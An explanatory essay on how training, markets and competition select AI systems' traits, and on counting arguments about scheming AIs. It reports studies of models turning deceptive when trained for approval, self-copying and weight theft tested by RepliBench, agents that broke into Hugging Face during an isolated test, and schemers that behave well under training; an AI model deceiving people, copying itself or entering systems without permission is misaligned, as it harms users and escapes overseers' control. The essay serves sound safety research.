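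### From training to sales

Training is the main process that shapes today's AI systems. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training measures how wrong each prediction is and uses a method called gradient descent to reduce the error by adjusting the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a high score.

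Neither method needs a population, because training repeatedly changes a single network. In the Price equation, these changes belong in the transmission term, which is the difference between a system and its successor. Training still filters tendencies, because one that lowers the score will probably disappear. A tendency that doesn't affect the score may stay or disappear by chance.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, estimates that the weights of one version of the model Llama 3 hold about 0.07 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens in its training data, or roughly a trillion bits in total. A developer who picks the best of 1,024 finished models supplies only ten bits of selection, and a customer who chooses among eight products supplies three. These few bits can still have a large effect, because developers who know what sells will train the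 next model to provide it.

The leading AI models now have nearly equal user ratings. Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Anthropic's best model had an Arena rating of 1,503 in March 2026 and OpenAI's had 1,481. On a chess-style scale, a 22-point gap means voters would be expected to prefer the higher-rated model in about 53% of comparisons. Stanford HAI expects competition to shift towards cost, reliability and performance in particular fields.

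Sales can change much faster. *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption* cites an index by the payments company Ramp, in which 34.4% of businesses used Anthropic in April 2026 and 32.3% used OpenAI. Anthropic's share had quadrupled in a year, while OpenAI's had hardly changed. If companies were organisms, this would be an enormous difference in fitness. But customers also choose on price, contracts and reputation, so a popular model may spread traits that did nothing to make it popular.

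Models that anyone may download have something closer to a family tree. Users of Hugging Face, a website that hosts such models, can modify a model and upload the result, which others can modify in turn. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analyses 1.86 million models there and traces how their recorded traits pass from parent to offspring and change. This shows inheritance and variation, but showing selection would also require evidence that some of these traits cause people to copy a model more often.

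### Karpathy's contrast with animals

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, thinks these filters produce a very different kind of mind from an animal's. In *The space of minds* (November 2025), he described animal intelligence as a single point, or a little cloud, in a large space of possible minds. Animals had to keep a body alive in a dangerous world, which gave them fear, anger and a drive for self-preservation. Competition to reproduce gave them an interest in power and status. Living in groups made them devote much of their brains to other animals' thoughts, alliances and feuds.

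Language models come from what he calls "commercial evolution". He derives four traits from it:

- A model that learns to imitate human text becomes a "shape shifter", able to write like almost anyone in its training data.
- Reinforcement learning on sets of problems gives it an urge to guess what kind of task it faces and what will earn a reward.
- Companies show different versions to different groups of users and keep those that bring more people back each day. This favours flattery.
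- Its abilities are uneven. An animal that fails at one important task may die, so animals need to be good at many things. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" survives.

In the interview with Patel, Karpathy describes a zebra that runs after its mother within minutes of birth, using abilities that evolution built in. Developers can't repeat evolution, so they train models to imitate the documents people have put on the internet. He says the result is more like a ghost than an animal.

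The contrast describes the pressures more convincingly than their results. People's writing is full of fear, ambition and self-defence, and a network can learn to reproduce these without having been in danger. Karpathy grants that language models remain partly rooted in animal intelligence because they learn from human artefacts. So a model that wasn't selected for survival may still behave as if it had a survival drive.

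The fourth trait may also fade. If customers want one model for everything and mock its failures in public, developers have a reason to fix those failures, even though a wrong answer doesn't eliminate a model.

### Models trained to please an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how training a model to win an audience's approval affects its honesty. They used two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with about eight billion weights each. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign messages for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each task used 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

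For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 simulated people who said which they preferred. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the preferred version. In a second method, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the simulated people had thought of both versions. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then checked the trained models' messages for several kinds of misconduct.

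The table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task and misconduct | Qwen: win rate | Qwen: misconduct before → after | Llama: win rate | Llama: misconduct before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
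| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populism | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Misconduct increased in nine of the ten cases. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from about one post in 60 to one in 21. In one example, a model trained with text feedback reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article had reported at least 78. Llama's posts, by contrast, became both more popular and more accurate, so audiences don't always reward falsehood.

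Most of the other changes are small in absolute terms. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 40%, but only from about nine pitches in 1,024 to 13, and the pitches hardly sold any better. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deception by 5.7%.

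El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56%), so training on the simulated audience's feedback also made the descriptions more appealing to humans.

The results mostly fit Harris's point that selection by evaluators can favour deception along with ability. However, the comparison is between trained and untrained models, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the audience's choices and how much from the extra training. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would help separate the two.

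### Agents that go bankrupt

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on whole populations that included a control of this kind. Each population had 20 agents running the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the instructions that a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents answered the same question, which involved multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers.

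In two markets, each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. One market charged 500 units for a wrong answer. The other charged nothing for wrong answers but one unit for every token the agent wrote. The experimenters removed agents that went bankrupt. To replace each one, they had Claude write a variation on the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a neutral version with no money, they removed two agents at random each round and copied random survivors. They ran each version ten times.

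| Version | Accuracy, first → last round | Tokens per answer, first → last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The starting agents were badly suited to both markets. At 37% accuracy, an agent in the first market earns 100 units per round but pays an average of 315 in fines, so it goes bankrupt in about five rounds. It needs 80% accuracy to break even. In the second market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens, and one that writes 309 also lasts about five rounds. The final average of 160 tokens was still too high to break even, so these populations were probably still adapting when the experiment ended.

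Accuracy collapsed in the second market, although nobody paid for inaccuracy. A model that writes out its working makes fewer mistakes but uses more tokens, so selection against token use also reduced accuracy. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. The surviving prompts contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory", and in eight of the ten runs every agent in the last round descended from a single founder. No agent could have planned this, because the agents had no memory, got no feedback, and didn't know the market's rules.

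Accuracy also rose in the neutral version, but with only ten runs the rise was not statistically significant. Claude may tend to add advice about working carefully when it rewrites a prompt, so some of the improvement in the first market could have come from this bias. Subtracting the neutral result would not properly correct for it, because the neutral populations replaced agents nearly three times as often as those in the first market, which gave any bias more chances to build up. The collapse in the second market is stronger evidence of selection because it went against the apparent bias.

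Pilgrim and colleagues compare the cheap, useless agents to the selfish ones that Hendrycks predicts. The comparison is fair under his broad definition of selfishness, but this market paid for every answer, right or wrong. A customer who checked the sums would soon have stopped buying. The experiment therefore applies most to work whose quality nobody checks, where selection can damage a trait that no one meant to select against.

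The same selection can also have different effects on different models, so its rules alone are not enough to predict every outcome. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents repeatedly decided how much to give one another. In each of ten generations, the better-scoring half survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those built on GPT-4o, and did not increase reliably among those built on Gemini 1.5. The experiment had no neutral version for comparison, so the differences may partly reflect how each model changes strategies when passing them on.

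### Models that copy themselves

In these experiments, people did the copying. A model that can use a computer might instead copy the file containing its own weights. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that such copies would be exact, so the weights would not vary and natural selection could not improve them.

Hintze therefore built tiny networks, with about 10,000 weights each, that made altered copies of themselves. Each network produced a text containing the program that copied and mutated the weights, along with a controller for a simple game. At the start, the controller handled half of the test cases correctly. Networks with better controllers had more offspring. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 networks at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations.

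The surviving controllers improved only to between 57% and 60% on average, because most mutations that had any effect damaged the copying program. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out. Twelve others stopped mutating because the line of code that altered the weights had by chance become a comment, which a computer ignores. Networks with this change spread because they never had broken offspring, but their descendants could not improve any further. Selection had produced, without anyone planning it, the exact copying that a singleton might impose on purpose.

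Hintze had more success with a lineage in which only the controller could mutate. That lineage reached a perfect score in 107 steps. So selection could work on these networks, but only when the design kept mutations out of the copying program.

A model can also reproduce by training a new network on its own output. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million weights. After about two days on a powerful rented processor, the new model could write out the copying instructions almost perfectly. But on standard tests, its advantage over guessing was only about a third of its parent's, and it differed most from its parent on text unlike what the parent would write unprompted. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more.

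Hintze concludes that large models are not currently on a path to evolving in these ways. That seems right for their weights, but Pilgrim's agents had identical weights and still evolved, because their prompts varied. A model that copied its weights exactly and also passed on notes to its copies could evolve the same way. Hintze also mentions, but didn't test, copying the weights and then training the copy further on inherited, varying data.

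### Personas that users pass on

Prompts can also spread without an experimenter. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) collects posts by people whose chatbots had taken on a mystical persona and claimed to be awake. Some users posted prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chats.

This is weak evidence that the personas evolve. The posts come from people who chose to publish them, and nobody knows how many readers tried a prompt and lost interest. Some users may have been playing along or writing the texts themselves. A persona could also appear in thousands of chats without any copying, because the same model may respond to lonely or mystical conversations in similar ways.

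A persona spreads by copying only if each post leads to more than one new post on average. Suppose 1,000 people read each post, 1% of them try the prompt, and 5% of those publish a version of their own. Each post then leads to an average of half a new post, so the persona dies out. If 20% publish a version instead, each post leads to two new ones, and the persona spreads until there are no new readers left.

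Like a chain letter, a prompt that made the chatbot ask its user to share it might raise that number without being useful to anybody. If this happened, selection would be favouring prompts that spread well, whether or not they were useful. Researchers could look for it by tracing which posts came from which and checking whether some wordings consistently led to more later posts.

### Does anything select for survival as such?

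Hardly anything seems to select AI models themselves for self-preservation. Training rewards a model's answers, and its score does not depend on whether it still exists the next day. Companies keep a model running while it is worth the expense and replace it when they have something better. A useful model therefore lasts longer, but it doesn't need any tendency to protect itself.

Training on long tasks could change this. If an agent scores nothing when its program crashes halfway through a task, training may strengthen habits such as saving backups and restarting after a failure. Those habits would be useful and mostly harmless, but the same training might also reward an agent for getting around a person who tried to stop it, unless developers penalised that.

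Some simulated AI agents reproduce without being told to. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes agents that gathered energy in a simulated landscape and could spend some of it on offspring. In one experiment their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps, and the paper suggests that they have "intrinsic reproductive drives". But food was plentiful and few agents died, so selection can't explain much of this behaviour. Imitation seems a simpler explanation, because the agents run on models trained on a great deal of text about living things, and the experimenters had given them the option to reproduce.

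*TerraLingua* (2026) has a better design for studying selection. Its agents die of old age or when they run out of energy, and their offspring inherit personality traits with small changes. A simulation like this could show whether a tendency to survive grows stronger over generations, especially if researchers compared it with a neutral version.

An AI system that survived by copying itself would also need practical skills. RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests whether models can obtain money and computers, steal their own weights, install themselves elsewhere and stay there. The five models in the original study could rent computers, write programs that spread by themselves, and steal weights protected by simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks, and the study concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat.

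The institute's later tests, in the third quarter of 2025, found several of these skills improving, though AISI cautions that this was only in controlled, simplified environments. Models have become more capable since, so these results don't show what current ones can do. RepliBench also tests the skills one at a time. AISI says a model that fails the tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but passing them all doesn't prove that it can. A model that can copy itself when a tester asks may also have no tendency to do so otherwise.

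In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face during a test in which they were supposed to work in isolation. The research organisation METR sent investigators to OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scoring them. This finding is somewhat uncertain because the investigators inferred the motive largely from the agents' own records. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

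If METR is right, the agents were trying to find out what earned a reward, much as Karpathy's second trait would suggest. This led them to cooperate with one another and enter a system they had no permission to use. An observer who saw only the break-in might have thought they wanted freedom or resources. The lack of selection for survival is therefore only modestly reassuring, since selection for high scores can also produce agents that evade control.

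### Who selects when AI does the research?

People still make the main decisions about which models to build, but AI systems do a growing share of the work that leads up to those decisions. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude does this work under human supervision. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and the line between helping with research and leading it isn't obvious.

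METR published a more independent study on 5 November 2026, after 11 weeks of work with Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It found that researchers remained in control and mainly used the models as assistants, but saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

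Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. This estimate is hard to compare with the rise in benchmark scores, but the two needn't conflict. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, all the work together would go only 1.85 times as fast. People may also overestimate how much a tool helps them.

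Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* describes other weaknesses in the study. Allowing for more sources of error, METR estimated the acceleration at between 1.3 and 3 times. The benchmarks may exaggerate progress because they cover tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic could censor confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than usual.

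Deciding what to do next in research matters more for selection than carrying the research out. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a project from April 2026 in which nine Claude agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. They closed 97% of a performance gap, whereas two human researchers closed 23% in a week. But that project had a clear numerical target. In a separate test of choosing the next step at difficult points in real research, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025.

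Even if a person makes the final choice, AI can do most of the selecting. Suppose an AI system tries 1,024 ways of training a model and shows the best four to a researcher, who picks one. The AI has supplied eight bits of selection and the researcher two. The researcher's choice could still matter most if it rules out a dangerous model, but the researcher can't choose a model the AI has already discarded.

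AI systems did some of this work in the experiments above. Claude rewrote the prompts for Pilgrim and colleagues, and its rewriting may have raised accuracy even without selection. For El and Zou, one OpenAI model acted as the audience and another as the judge. If developers build real models in a similar way, a bias in the AI that writes or grades the material can affect every later model built from it.

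Language models tend to prefer their own writing to that of other models, a bias that Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024. Suppose two equally good styles of model start out equally common, and an AI grader's preference for its own style multiplies the ratio of that style to the other by 52/48 in each round of selection. After 20 rounds, the grader's style is about five times as common as the other. This doesn't require the grader to have any loyalty to its own kind, and a human who saw only the scores might conclude that the winning style was better.

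## Which minds should a forecast of advanced AI start from?

Someone forecasting whether advanced AI systems will care about people could start from all possible minds. For almost any goal, some possible mind has it, so nobody should assume that a machine will have humane values just because it is intelligent. The forecaster could instead start from only the minds that people can build, or only those that would survive a long competition, and ask what they want. On this view, a mind that nobody will ever make is irrelevant to the forecast, even if it is easy to describe.

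These answers conflict less than they seem to. People mostly start from the whole space to deny that there is any guarantee, and from a smaller set to estimate probabilities. Problems arise when someone uses the whole space to estimate a probability.

### From possible to likely

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely they are. Bostrom originally described intelligence and final goals as axes "along which possible artificial intellects can freely vary". Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist.

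Arbital uses the thesis mainly against claims that some outcome is inevitable, such as that every AI will end up wanting only its own survival, or that an AI built to make paperclips will reflect, find the goal stupid and decide to value all sapient life. If these claims are false, it is possible to build a nice AI, but it is also possible to try and fail, and the resulting AI will not automatically decide to be nice.

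Even if almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, as the orthogonality thesis claims, some combinations could be more likely than others. A machine's intelligence may therefore be some guide to what it wants. The thesis's name can suggest otherwise, because orthogonal variables in statistics are uncorrelated. Similarly, a taxi can drive to any address at any hour, but at eight in the morning a large share of taxis are heading for stations and offices.

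Critics accuse people who worry about AI of exploiting this ambiguity by defending, when challenged, the modest claim that a hostile superintelligence is possible, and then carrying on as if they had shown that one is likely or even nearly certain. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* makes a similar distinction. On a minimal reading, the thesis gives developers a reason to work on their systems' goals as well as their abilities. But the classic arguments for AI risk generally depend on a stronger version, about what is highly likely without fundamental scientific and philosophical breakthroughs.

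The accusation is fair against anyone who thinks the thesis is enough to establish the stronger claim. But that claim could be true for other reasons, and the mere possibility that it is true can justify precautions.

### Counting goals

The usual way to argue from which minds are possible to which are likely is a counting argument. Most of the goals an AI could have leave no place for humans, so an AI will probably have goals of that kind unless something steers it towards the few that leave room for us.

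Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, discusses a version of this argument about schemers, which are AIs that behave well during training so that they can pursue other goals later. In this version, a model that earns high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now will help it achieve that goal. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that earn high reward, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

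In the 2024 AI Optimists essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answer with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. A neural network learns to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 worked sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so an enormous number of functions fit the 992 examples. One picked at random would get only about 5,000 of the remaining sums right. By the counting argument, a trained network should therefore be useless at sums it hasn't seen, but real networks do much better.

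Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who produced useless networks by rewarding them for failing on new examples. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on others. Many had weights quite similar to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds. So something that the count leaves out must explain why ordinary training doesn't find the useless ones.

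### The choice of measure

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that every possible outcome gets the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The rule works for the faces of a die because manufacturers make dice to land on each face equally often. But it fails if we apply it to the angles at which a die could come to rest, since it then implies that dice will often end up balanced on a corner. It also gives every event a probability of 50% if the outcomes are "it happens" and "it doesn't".

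*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (May 2026) makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. Draw a circle, and inside it an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. Then draw a chord, a straight line across the circle, at random. How likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer depends on how one draws the chord:

- **Choose both ends at random on the circle.** If one end is at a corner of the triangle, the other must land on the opposite third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
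- **Choose a random radius and a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles.** The point must lie in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- **Choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.** The midpoint must lie in a circle half as wide, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method is random and gives equal chances to every option in some set. Thinking harder about chords won't show which method is right, because the question doesn't specify how to draw the chord.

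The share of possible goals that are good also depends on how finely we divide them. If a list contains only "help people" and "make paperclips", half the goals on it are good. Splitting "make paperclips" into a thousand goals, one for each alloy, lowers that share to about one in a thousand. Splitting "help people" into a thousand ways of helping instead raises it to 99.9%.

The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested applying the principle of indifference only to whatever is most fundamental, meaning whatever explains the rest. Belrose and Pope don't accept this, but they argue that even if it is right, it justifies counting possible goals only if an AI's goal is something like a separate component that explains its behaviour. They expect instead that training produces many habits that depend on context, and that "goal" is a label people attach afterwards to a pattern in the behaviour.

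Even an explicit inner objective may matter less than it seems. In one thought experiment, a hospital program asks a language model for many operation plans and picks the one that a second network scores as least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Given enough plans to choose from, the program would find ones that exploit quirks in the scoring, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than start blackmailing administrators. The argument is convincing for that design, but less so for agents that developers train on the actual results of long plans, because such training rewards whatever plans work.

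### Do the replies rescue the count?

In the comments on the essay, defenders of counting objected that Belrose and Pope should have counted networks instead of functions. Many different networks compute the same function, and more networks compute a simple function than a complicated one. Counting networks therefore favours simple functions such as addition.

Counting programs instead of functions can change the result greatly. Suppose that programs are 20,000 bits long and that a program for addition needs only 1,000 of those bits. The computer ignores the rest, so the program has 2^19,000 versions. A program that stores the 992 answers in a table needs about 14,000 bits for the answers alone, so it has at most 2^6,000 versions. The adders therefore outnumber the tables by at least 2^13,000 to one, even though nearly every function that fits the examples is useless.

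Steven Byrnes, one of the commenters, argues that counting and simplicity describe the same weights, and that the worry about goals still applies after the correction. "Pursue a goal", where the goal is whatever happens to be in a certain part of the memory, is a shorter specification than "pursue helpfulness". Training won't remove the arbitrary goal if the system is clever enough to see that giving the right answers now will serve that goal later.

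This is a good reply because training will correct a network that gets sums wrong, whereas a competent schemer passes every test whatever its goals. But the reply assumes that the system understands its own training and plans around it. Byrnes accepts that counting is negligible evidence if scheming of that kind is unrealistic for other reasons. He also accepts that deception takes extra computation, since a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story, though he thinks this may be a very weak reason for optimism.

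Another commenter asked what counting adds once some goals get more weight than others. Most lottery tickets lose, so yours probably will, but only because every ticket has the same chance of winning. If a biased coin has landed heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that it lands heads close to 60% of the time. The reply was that you always need some measure, but that under every reasonable measure most goals differ from what people want.

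The same claim came up in the discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, whose author called it a counting argument about counting arguments and offered a comparison with DNA. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, only a tiny fraction may produce legs, and the rest may produce blobs of brain. But legs are common among clever animals on Earth because evolution favoured legs. Nobody knows how hard it is to design a training process that similarly favours leaving humans alive.

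One defender of counting made up some numbers on the spot as an illustration. A randomly chosen superintelligent network might have a one in 10^9999 chance of being friendly. Starting from a network trained to predict human text might raise the chance to about 20%, and further training might raise it to 50%. Even on these figures, the final answer depends almost entirely on what training does and hardly at all on the count.

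Training can find extremely rare kinds of networks if it supplies the right information. Picking out a goal that only one network in 2^10,000 has would take 10,000 bits, and by the estimate quoted earlier, the weights of a large language model hold roughly a trillion bits from its training data. A random network has a negligible chance of writing good English, yet training routinely produces networks that do. So the dispute is about whether the training data can distinguish the goal that developers want from other goals that would produce the same behaviour.

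An experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2023) shows both outcomes on a small scale. They trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to correct this. The agent could have learned countless stranger rules that fitted those levels, but it learned to get the coin. However, somebody had to think of moving the coin, and a similar test won't reveal the goal of an AI that knows when people are testing it and behaves well for that reason.

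Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability that scheming will appear spontaneously in future AI systems is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of counting can't support such a low figure, because it removes a reason to expect scheming without giving a reason to expect its absence. They do briefly offer some reasons to expect its absence. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. Arguments like this are more useful than counting in either direction because they are about training itself, but this one seems too tentative to justify a probability as low as 0.1%.

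### Counting the survivors

The same objection applies to starting only from lasting minds, because the claim that most of them will be highly intelligent also depends on what one counts. If simple programs make up most of the survivors but intelligent agents hold most of the resources, the claim is false when each mind counts equally but true when minds are weighted by the resources they hold.

A forecast based on selection also has to weight the possible competitive environments, and there is no more natural way to weight these than there is to weight goals. People who expect selection to favour intelligence usually imagine many rivals in a rich and changing environment. A poor environment might instead favour small programs that use few resources, and an environment with a human breeder might favour obedience.

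For minds that copy themselves, the weights have a definite form. If kind *i* starts with a share pᵢ of the population and multiplies by gᵢ in every period, its share after t periods is

pᵢgᵢᵗ / (p₁g₁ᵗ + p₂g₂ᵗ + … + pₙgₙᵗ)

The p's depend on which minds people or other processes produce, and the g's depend on selection. If two kinds grow equally fast, their ratio never changes. Suppose makers start with two such kinds, with three patient agents that want to make paperclips for every patient agent that wants happy people. The ratio stays three to one. A forecaster who looked only at survival would know that the survivors are patient, but would have to look at which minds the makers produced to learn what the survivors want.

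### Early minds and late minds

The formula also shows when selection starts to matter. Suppose that 5% of the minds people build are of a type that outgrows the rest by 10% per period. Its share of the total then develops as follows:

| Periods | Share of the faster type |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 20 | 26% |
| 31 | 50% |
| 50 | 86% |
| 80 | 99% |

After five periods, a prediction that a typical mind is of the faster type would be wrong about 92% of the time, because the first powerful minds reflect their makers. After 80 periods, selection would make the same prediction right 99% of the time.

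How long a type takes to spread depends more on its growth advantage than on how rare it is at the start. If the type starts a hundred times rarer, it takes about 80 periods to reach half of the total instead of 31. If instead its advantage is ten times smaller, it takes almost 300. A type that nobody builds stays absent unless another mind changes into it or creates it.

How long this takes depends on the length of a period. The faster type needs three decades to reach half if each period is a yearly generation of commercial models, but a month if software can copy itself and compete for computers every day.

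The example also assumes that the makers build one batch of minds and then stop. If they instead replace a tenth of the population in every period with new minds, of which 5% are again of the faster type, that type's share rises only to about 18% and stays there, however long the competition lasts. If they replace a fifth, it settles at about 8%. The faster type therefore takes over only if the makers lose control of the supply or start building whatever is spreading fastest.

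Lock-in would end selection early. If one mind took control after five periods, and every mind were equally likely to do so, the faster type would have an 8% chance of controlling the far future. In reality the chances would be unequal, because the ability to seize power differs from the ability to spread. But the winner would still come from the early population, so its goals would mostly reflect what its makers did.

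### How an AI's origin constrains its values

If early minds reflect their makers, a forecaster needs to know how the method of making a mind affects what it values. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) compares several methods. Human-based AI consists of enhanced humans or emulations of human brains, and Chalmers expects it to share the basic values of the humans it comes from. Circumstances could still change less basic values. For example, a shared desire for self-preservation might lead emulations to value emulations more highly than ordinary humans do. Human-based AI would also inherit human faults, though we at least understand them.

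For other kinds of AI, the method used to build them matters more. Programmers who write a system directly can perhaps specify its goals, for instance as a utility function. If a system learns or evolves, they control only its starting state, the algorithm and the process, though they can influence its values by rewarding or selecting certain actions. Chalmers worries most about evolved systems, because a system that evolved by maximising its own reproduction isn't especially likely to defer to another species.

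Current language models don't fit neatly on either side of this division. They aren't emulations of anyone's brain, but they first learn to imitate human writing, and developers then reward them for certain results. Chalmers's reasoning would suggest that the imitation produces fairly familiar values and the rewards produce less predictable ones, with the balance depending on how much each shapes the system.

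Good values in the first generation may not last, even without competition. An AI usually has an instrumental reason to pass on its values, but Chalmers points out that any improvement can have unforeseen effects, and that an AI in a crisis might have to create a powerful successor without time to get the successor's values right. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving the original values, and a failure is permanent, those values have about a 60% chance of surviving ten handovers and an 8% chance of surviving fifty. What we know about the makers would then be a much better guide to the first few generations than to the fiftieth.

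The values can also be dangerous without being hostile. Chalmers says that if a powerful system values scientific progress but is neutral about human existence, we can't expect humans to survive in the long run.

The argument so far assumes that intelligence doesn't directly affect values. Chalmers associates this assumption with David Hume, for whom a perfectly rational being could want anything. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be moral. If Kant was right and greater intelligence brings more of this kind of rationality, an intelligence explosion could also bring an explosion of morality. A very intelligent machine might then reject its makers' values as irrational, whether those values were good or bad. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain.

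Arbital sides with Hume, using the example of a paperclip maker that computes answers only to factual questions, such as how many paperclips each plan would produce. Such a machine doesn't disagree with anyone about right and wrong, because it doesn't evaluate moral questions at all. Defining "intelligent" to exclude the machine wouldn't change what it can build. The example is a strong reason to think that such a machine is possible, but it doesn't show that training on human writing, which is full of moral argument, tends to produce one.

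### Matching the question to the set

A forecaster can use all three sets of minds, for different questions:

| Question | Minds to start from | What determines their weights |
|---|---|---|
| Does intelligence guarantee kindness? | Possible minds | No weights needed, since one exception is enough |
| What will the first powerful AI systems want? | Reachable minds | Makers' methods, data and customers |
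| Which minds will control the far future? | Lasting minds | Starting shares and growth rates, or whoever ends the competition |
| What would a mind from elsewhere in the universe be like? | Lasting minds of many origins | How often each kind arises, and how far and how long it spreads |

For the first powerful systems, the starting point also depends on whether the forecast is about what a typical system will be like or what any of them might be like. If each system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having a dangerous goal, a typical system is safe, but there is a 63% chance that at least one in a thousand is dangerous, provided the risks are independent. If all thousand are copies of one model, the risks aren't independent, and probably either all of them have the goal or none do. A developer predicting a product's usual behavior can concentrate on common kinds of mind, but someone designing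 safeguards has to consider rare ones too.

Which minds will prevail in the far future depends on whether competition continues, which is unclear. A forecaster could give each case a probability. For example, there might be a 60% chance that some power ends the competition early and a 40% chance that it goes on for a very long time. If a kind of mind has a 10% chance of prevailing in the first case and a 90% chance in the second, its overall chance is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 42%. Most of the disagreement between people who study the makers of AI and people who study selection may be about how likely the competition is to end early.

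Selection should matter most for minds elsewhere in the universe. We know nothing about their makers, and these minds needn't have learned from anything like human writing. But the minds we are likely to meet are not a representative sample of those that arise. Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred expands, and that it occupies a million times as much space as each of the others. Expanding civilisations would then occupy about 99.99% of all occupied space, so a traveller who came across an inhabited place would almost certainly have met one of them. Long-lived civilisations would also be over-represented, because those that died out early would no longer be there to meet.

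We could therefore say more about how such minds behave than about what they want. They would probably be good at travelling, surviving and keeping what they had taken. But if their kind were patient, they might have spread to make people happy, to make paperclips, or for some purpose no human has thought of.
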